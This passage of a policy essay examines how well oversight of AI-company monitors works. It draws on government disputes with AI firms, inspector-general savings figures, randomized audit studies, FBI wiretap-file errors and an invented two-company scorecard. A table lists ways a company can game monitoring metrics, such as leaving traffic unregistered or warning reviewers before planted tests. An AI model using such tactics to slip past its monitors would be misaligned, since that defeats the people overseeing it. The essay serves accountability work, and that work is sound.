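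California went straight to the strongest measure, suing OpenAI in November for civil penalties and a court order. A lawsuit also lets the state demand internal records as evidence. The state filed four months after the Hugging Face break-in, and a judgment could take years. A regulator with the right to a written answer might have made OpenAI explain the unauthorized traffic back in May.

### When the overseer uses its power as leverage

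A government that can stop an AI system can also threaten to stop it in order to get something else. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get US approval before letting foreign nationals use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export control law. Anthropic blocked both models for everyone, and the Cato Institute noted that the administration gave no public explanation. Frazier's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026) objected that the administration had singled out one company. The government may have had good reasons for the order, but unless it states them, outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified or arbitrary.

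Anthropic's longer dispute is with the Pentagon. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted terms that allowed "all lawful use." When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts government use of its products.

The government makes a serious argument that elected officials and Congress, not a supplier, should decide what the military may lawfully do, and that a commander can't rely on a tool whose maker might restrict it during an operation. Anthropic answers that the government is free to buy from someone else, but not to punish a company for the conditions it asked for. The government's conduct weakens its claim of danger. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, one group of officials was phasing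 out Anthropic's models while another was expanding agencies' access to Mythos.

The courts have disagreed, partly because the government used two different laws. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounts that a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March. In August the California court found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the August and September rulings. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood as of mid-November.

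The appeals court's reasoning could affect how companies monitor government users. A company needs some influence over its models to block misuse or repair a faulty classifier. If officials may treat that influence as a danger, they have an argument for demanding that the company exempt government users from its monitors, and a company that fears being designated next might agree.

The FRONTIER Act would guard against some of this by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still cite other grounds, such as foreign access or the supply chain, as they did in both disputes with Anthropic. The bill also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the licensed evaluators might have no duty to examine how agencies use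 these models.

Weak regulators would not solve the problem, since the government used older laws against Anthropic without any AI regulator. A safer design separates the office that can stop a model from the departments that buy it. Every order should have published reasons and an end date, and a judge should be able to review it within days. The overseer should not be able to request an exemption for its own government. An agency that needs one should apply through the same register as everyone else, with a named official who is accountable for it.

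## Testing whether oversight works

An overseer can use all its powers and still leave an AI monitor no better than before. Suppose Tamarack's overseer publishes 12 reports and makes 80 recommendations in its first year. Those numbers measure its activity, but its effect is what changes at Tamarack as a result, such as reviewers catching more planted violations or staff forgetting fewer exemptions. Activity is much easier to count, so overseers tend to report it, sometimes in a way that makes it look like effect.

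### How inspectors general count their savings

The best-known number about US inspectors general is their return on each dollar of budget. The inspectors' council, CIGIE, published the latest figure in its *Annual Report to the President and Congress* in February 2026. In fiscal year 2025, about 13,800 staff issued 1,999 reports and closed 15,916 investigations. CIGIE puts the potential savings at $65.6 billion.

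| Part | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Funds to be put to better use | $22.9 billion | Money an agency could save or use better by following the auditors' advice |
| Questioned costs | $22.1 billion | Past spending that auditors think broke a rule, lacked documents or was unnecessary |
| Investigative receivables and recoveries | $20.6 billion | Fines, restitution and settlements from court cases, plus voluntary repayments |

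The inspectors' budgets came to about $3.9 billion, and 65.6 ÷ 3.9 gives the advertised return of about $17 per dollar.

More than two-thirds of the total is the value that auditors put on their own recommendations. A recommendation's full value stays in the total even if managers reject it. A questioned cost may also not be a loss. For example, the Agriculture Department's inspector general identified $548 million in "unsupported costs" in a relief program for farm and food workers because the department could not show how it had made sure that grantees spent the money properly. Some of that money may have gone where Congress intended.

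The last part is firmer, but CIGIE counts what courts order people to pay, and a convicted fraudster may have no money left to pay it. CIGIE also notes that more than one office may report the results of the same defense contract audit. The $3.9 billion leaves out what the FBI and prosecutors spend on joint cases.

A more cautious estimate needs two more numbers. If agencies really save a share *a* of the audit amounts, and the government collects a share *c* of the payments, then

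return per dollar = (45*a* + 20.6*c*) ÷ 3.9.

The advertised $17 return assumes that agencies save all of the audit amounts and that the government collects all of the payments. If both shares were 50%, the return would be $8.40. If agencies saved only 20% and the government collected half, it would be about $5. Inspectors general may still be a good investment, but we can't tell how good from the $17 figure. Even the lower figures assume that nobody else would have found the waste or fraud.

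The audit amounts also vary too much to track performance. Funds to be put to better use fell from $74.6 billion in fiscal year 2023 to $26.4 billion in 2024, and nothing suggests that inspectors did that much worse work in 2024. Yet politicians treat the ratio as a result. A report from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee described the 2024 total, most of it potential savings, as "an $18 return for every dollar invested."

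Counting the recommendations that agencies carry out would be more informative. POGO's *Shining a Brighter Light on the Work of Our Federal Watchdogs* reported that inspectors general made more than 7,000 recommendations in 2018 and that agencies had left thousands undone. GAO tracks its own recommendations, and according to FedScoop, agencies have carried out about 77% of those it has made since 2011 on duplication and cost savings. But an overseer could raise that share by recommending only easy changes, and an agency can carry out a recommendation that turns out not to help.

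### Why correcting findings may not fix the system

In *Monitoring Government* (1993), the political scientist Paul Light argued that inspectors general rely too much on checking compliance, which means looking for broken rules after the event and recommending tighter rules or punishments. This approach produces many findings quickly, and politicians can take credit for them. But it does little to give an agency the trained staff, working systems and sensible program design that would prevent the next failure. Building that capacity costs money, takes years and gives an inspector few findings to announce.

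At Tamarack, the overseer might find 40 exemptions with no end date. Tamarack adds the dates and reports that it has fixed every problem the overseer found. Next quarter there are 40 more, because the request form lets people leave the date blank and only two employees handle all the requests. The overseer would do more good by recommending a form that requires an end date and a third employee to handle requests.

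Niskanen Center's *Oversight is good news for state capacity* adds that too much attention to process can make officials neglect their agency's purpose. The argument has limits for AI monitors, where some procedures directly protect people. For example, if an exemption lacks a required second approval, that matters even if the exemption was harmless. An overseer who helps design the system may also find it awkward to criticize it later.

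### Three studies that measured an effect

To measure the effect of oversight, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. Comparing inspected organizations with uninspected ones can be badly misleading. Safety regulators, for example, often visit a workplace because someone was hurt there, so inspected workplaces may look more dangerous even if inspections help. Choosing at random which workplaces to inspect removes this error, but *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that statistical adjustments may not.

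California's workplace safety regulator chooses some of its inspections at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told Congress. The researchers detected no harm to jobs, sales or the firms' survival, although a study of this size could miss a small effect. Injury counts also depend on what workers and employers report, and an inspection might change reporting as well as the number of accidents.

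Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared the spending that officials reported with an independent estimate. The study covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Before construction began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that the government's audit agency would certainly audit them, while the others kept their usual audit chance of about 4%. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

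When the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from them to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost, and counted the gap between that and the village's reported spending as missing money. The gap averaged 27.7% of spending in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2% in villages that expected one. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, since one of Olken's analyses put it at under five percentage points, small enough to be due to chance.

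The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' advice. Villages did about as well when auditors visited only after construction as when they also visited during it. An audit cost about $335 per village and reduced missing money by about $468.

Even so, almost a fifth of the money was missing in the audited villages. Auditors found problems in 90% of these villages, but most were procedural faults, such as missing receipts, that would not support a prosecution. These findings were still useful, because villages with better paperwork scores also had less money missing. The audits may also have encouraged favors that auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. The experiment lasted for only one project, and over several years officials might learn to bribe the auditors.

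Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) studied the longer-term effects of audits in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* Starting in 2003, Brazil's federal government chose towns by public lottery and sent auditors to examine how they spent federal money. By early 2015 it had audited 1,949 towns, some more than once. The researchers compared towns facing their first audit with towns that had been audited before.

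The previously audited towns had 7.9% fewer acts of corruption, and an audit made later legal action against a town's officials 20% more likely. News of audits also spread. In towns with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbor was associated with a further 7.5% drop in corruption. Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the overall effect, though this figure comes from a theoretical model of how mayors behave.

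The study measured corruption using the auditors' own reports, so mayors who had learned to hide it better would look more honest. The researchers tested for this and found no sign of it. They also found no effect on mismanagement, such as badly stored medical supplies, which fits Light's view that audits deter wrongdoing without improving capacity. That support is weak because the margin of error runs from roughly a 10% drop in mismanagement to a 6% rise. Audits may therefore have reduced mismanagement as much as they reduced corruption.

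### The errors behind FBI wiretap applications

Most of what AI monitors do is secret, so they have more in common with surveillance programs than with village roads. To wiretap someone in the United States as a suspected foreign agent, the FBI must persuade the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the suspicion is well founded. Only the government appears before the judge, and the target can rarely dispute the facts later. Since 2001 the FBI has therefore required its agents to keep a file with a document supporting every fact in an application. A supervisor must check the file and sign a form.

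In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported serious errors in four applications from one politically sensitive investigation, then began checking whether the problem was wider. The inspector general's *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2020) gave the first results. Auditors had picked 29 applications from more than 700 that eight field offices had made over five years. The FBI could not find the supporting file for four of them. The other 25 all contained statements that their files contradicted or did not clearly support, with an average of about 20 such problems per application and about 65 in the worst one.

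In April 2020 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered the government to examine all 29 applications, as its *Order Granting Extension Of Time* (2020) recounts. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that the Justice Department told the court of 209 errors and judged four of them material, meaning that they could have influenced the court's decision. In one of the four, the application stated that the target had expressed support for an organization but left out evidence that the target had said so to provoke the police. The 205 errors that the department judged not material included 38 typing errors, but also a claim that a target had returned from a country of concern when the file showed a trip to another continent.

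For another 209 statements, the FBI found adequate support only after searching outside the file. It also checked its files for more than 7,000 applications and found that at least 183 files were missing or incomplete.

The FBI's internal checks had not exactly missed the problem. Lawyers from the FBI and the Justice Department regularly reviewed a few applications from each field office. Reports on 42 applications from the same eight offices listed about 390 problems, and only three applications came out clean. But several features of the reviews kept anyone from acting on the pattern:

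- Agents knew in advance which application the lawyers would review and could gather missing documents beforehand, so the reviews did not test whether the files were complete.
- The reports rated none of the 390 problems as material. The Justice Department was supposed to make that judgment, but it had not formally received the FBI lawyers' reports, which contained about 250 of them.
- FBI headquarters tracked whether the lawyers had completed their reviews, and did not add up what they had found.
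- Supervisors usually left no trace of their own check except a signature.

Headquarters was measuring activity, and by that measure the system worked.

The Justice Department concluded that none of the 209 errors undermined the court's decisions, which is some reassurance, but the department was judging its own applications. The audit shows that a safeguard the court relied on often failed. It can't show whether any wiretap was unjustified, because the inspector general did not rate the errors' importance or look for relevant facts that agents had left out. The small sample also doesn't give reliable rates, because the auditors did not choose it at random. Four of its 29 files (14%) were missing, compared with under 3% missing or incomplete in the FBI's own count.

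The Justice Department has since stopped giving agents advance notice of its reviews and begun checking some applications for omitted facts. The FBI also set up its internal audit office. The inspector general made ten recommendations and closed five on publication, largely because the FBI and the department had revised their policies. The audit could not show whether agents now make fewer errors, because all 29 applications predated the reforms. Finding out would require checking a new sample in the same way.

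### What carries over to AI monitors

Several of these findings should apply to AI companies. People behaved better when they expected someone they did not control to check their work, so Tamarack's staff should know that the overseer will examine some exemptions every month, but not which ones. The overseer should also watch for problems moving elsewhere. If it audits only the main coding agents, a hurried team may start using an unaudited tool.

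The ability to measure the final outcome doesn't carry over to AI oversight. Injuries and gravel can be counted, but the worst failures of AI systems are rare. If a company has gone three years without a disaster, its yearly risk could still be as high as 63%, because at that risk three clean years in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.37³). Concealed misuse is also hard to measure, because when an overseer reports fewer cases of managers searching the monitor's records for critics, the managers may have stopped or become better at hiding it.

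There are also too few leading AI companies for a trial. Suppose six took part and a lottery gave three of them an overseer. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even if all three with an overseer did better than every company without one, the chance of this happening by luck would be 1 in 20. The companies would also react to one another's audits, as Brazilian towns did, which would make the two groups harder to compare.

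A company could instead run the trial internally. Tamarack might randomly choose half its research teams for monthly audits and compare the two groups using planted tests, much as the Gujarat experiment used repeat measurements to check its auditors. If reviewers normally report 70% of planted violations and audits raise this to 85%, Tamarack would need about 120 tests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about five tests a week in total for a year. Each group would need its own reviewers, or the audits would affect both. Tamarack would learn whether audits make its reviewers more careful, but not how much they lower the risk of a disaster.

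### A scorecard for two companies

Outsiders can't run such a trial, but a customer, journalist or legislator can ask for six numbers every quarter. The scorecard below compares Tamarack with Birchfield, another invented AI company.

| Measure | Tamarack | Birchfield |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 62% | 97% |
| Open exemptions, and their median age | 41, 35 days | 6, 410 days |
| Planted violations that a person reported | 31 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
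| Median time from alert to decision | 6 days | 1 day |
| Overseer's findings corrected on time | 14 of 20 | 9 of 9 |
| Overseer's requests refused | 3 of 50 | 0 of 4 |

Birchfield looks better on every measure except the age of its exemptions. But a company can improve any of these numbers without improving its monitor, so each one needs a follow-up question.

| Measure | How a company can game it | What to ask |
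|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Leave unregistered traffic out of the total, or monitor large amounts of harmless traffic | What share of all requests at the model servers does the monitor examine, and which sensitive route has the lowest share? |
| Exemptions | Merge many into one, or close and reopen them to reset their age | How many people and requests does each one cover, and when did each group first become exempt? |
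| Planted tests | Use easy violations, or warn the reviewers | Who wrote the tests, and which routes did they cover? |
| Time to decision | Close alerts without investigating, or leave unresolved ones out of the median | How old is the oldest open alert, and how many closed alerts did a second reader reopen? |
| Findings corrected | Press the overseer for easy findings, or count a new policy as a correction | Did the overseer test again after the correction? |
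| Requests refused | Delay an answer without ever refusing, or discourage requests | What did the overseer ask for, and how long did each answer take? |

According to Birchfield's answers, its register includes only 60% of the requests its servers handle, so the monitor covers 97% of that 60%, or about 58% of all requests. One of its six exemptions applies to every contractor. The monitoring team wrote all 20 planted tests itself and ran them on the public chatbot. Software closes most alerts within minutes, and the nine corrected findings all concerned the wording of policies. The overseer made only four requests in three months, none of them for logs.

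Tamarack's numbers look worse partly because its overseer examined more, but they also reflect real problems. Reviewers missed nine of the 40 planted violations, and Tamarack left six findings uncorrected after the deadline. An outsider should ask about those problems before worrying about small changes between quarters. A drop from 31 reported violations to 28 next quarter might be chance, because with only 40 planted, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 88%.

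The overseer should calculate the numbers directly from the servers and logs, using definitions that stay fixed for at least a year. If a definition has to change, the company should publish that quarter's result under both the old and new definitions. Combining the six numbers into a single grade would be a mistake, because excellent response times could then hide a training cluster that nobody monitors.

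Companies could publish the overall figures but share details that would help an attacker, such as coverage by route, only with the overseer. Outsiders would then have to trust the overseer to report a dangerous gap. They could partly check whether that trust is warranted by asking how many serious gaps the overseer has found, how long each stayed open, and whether the company has fixed them.
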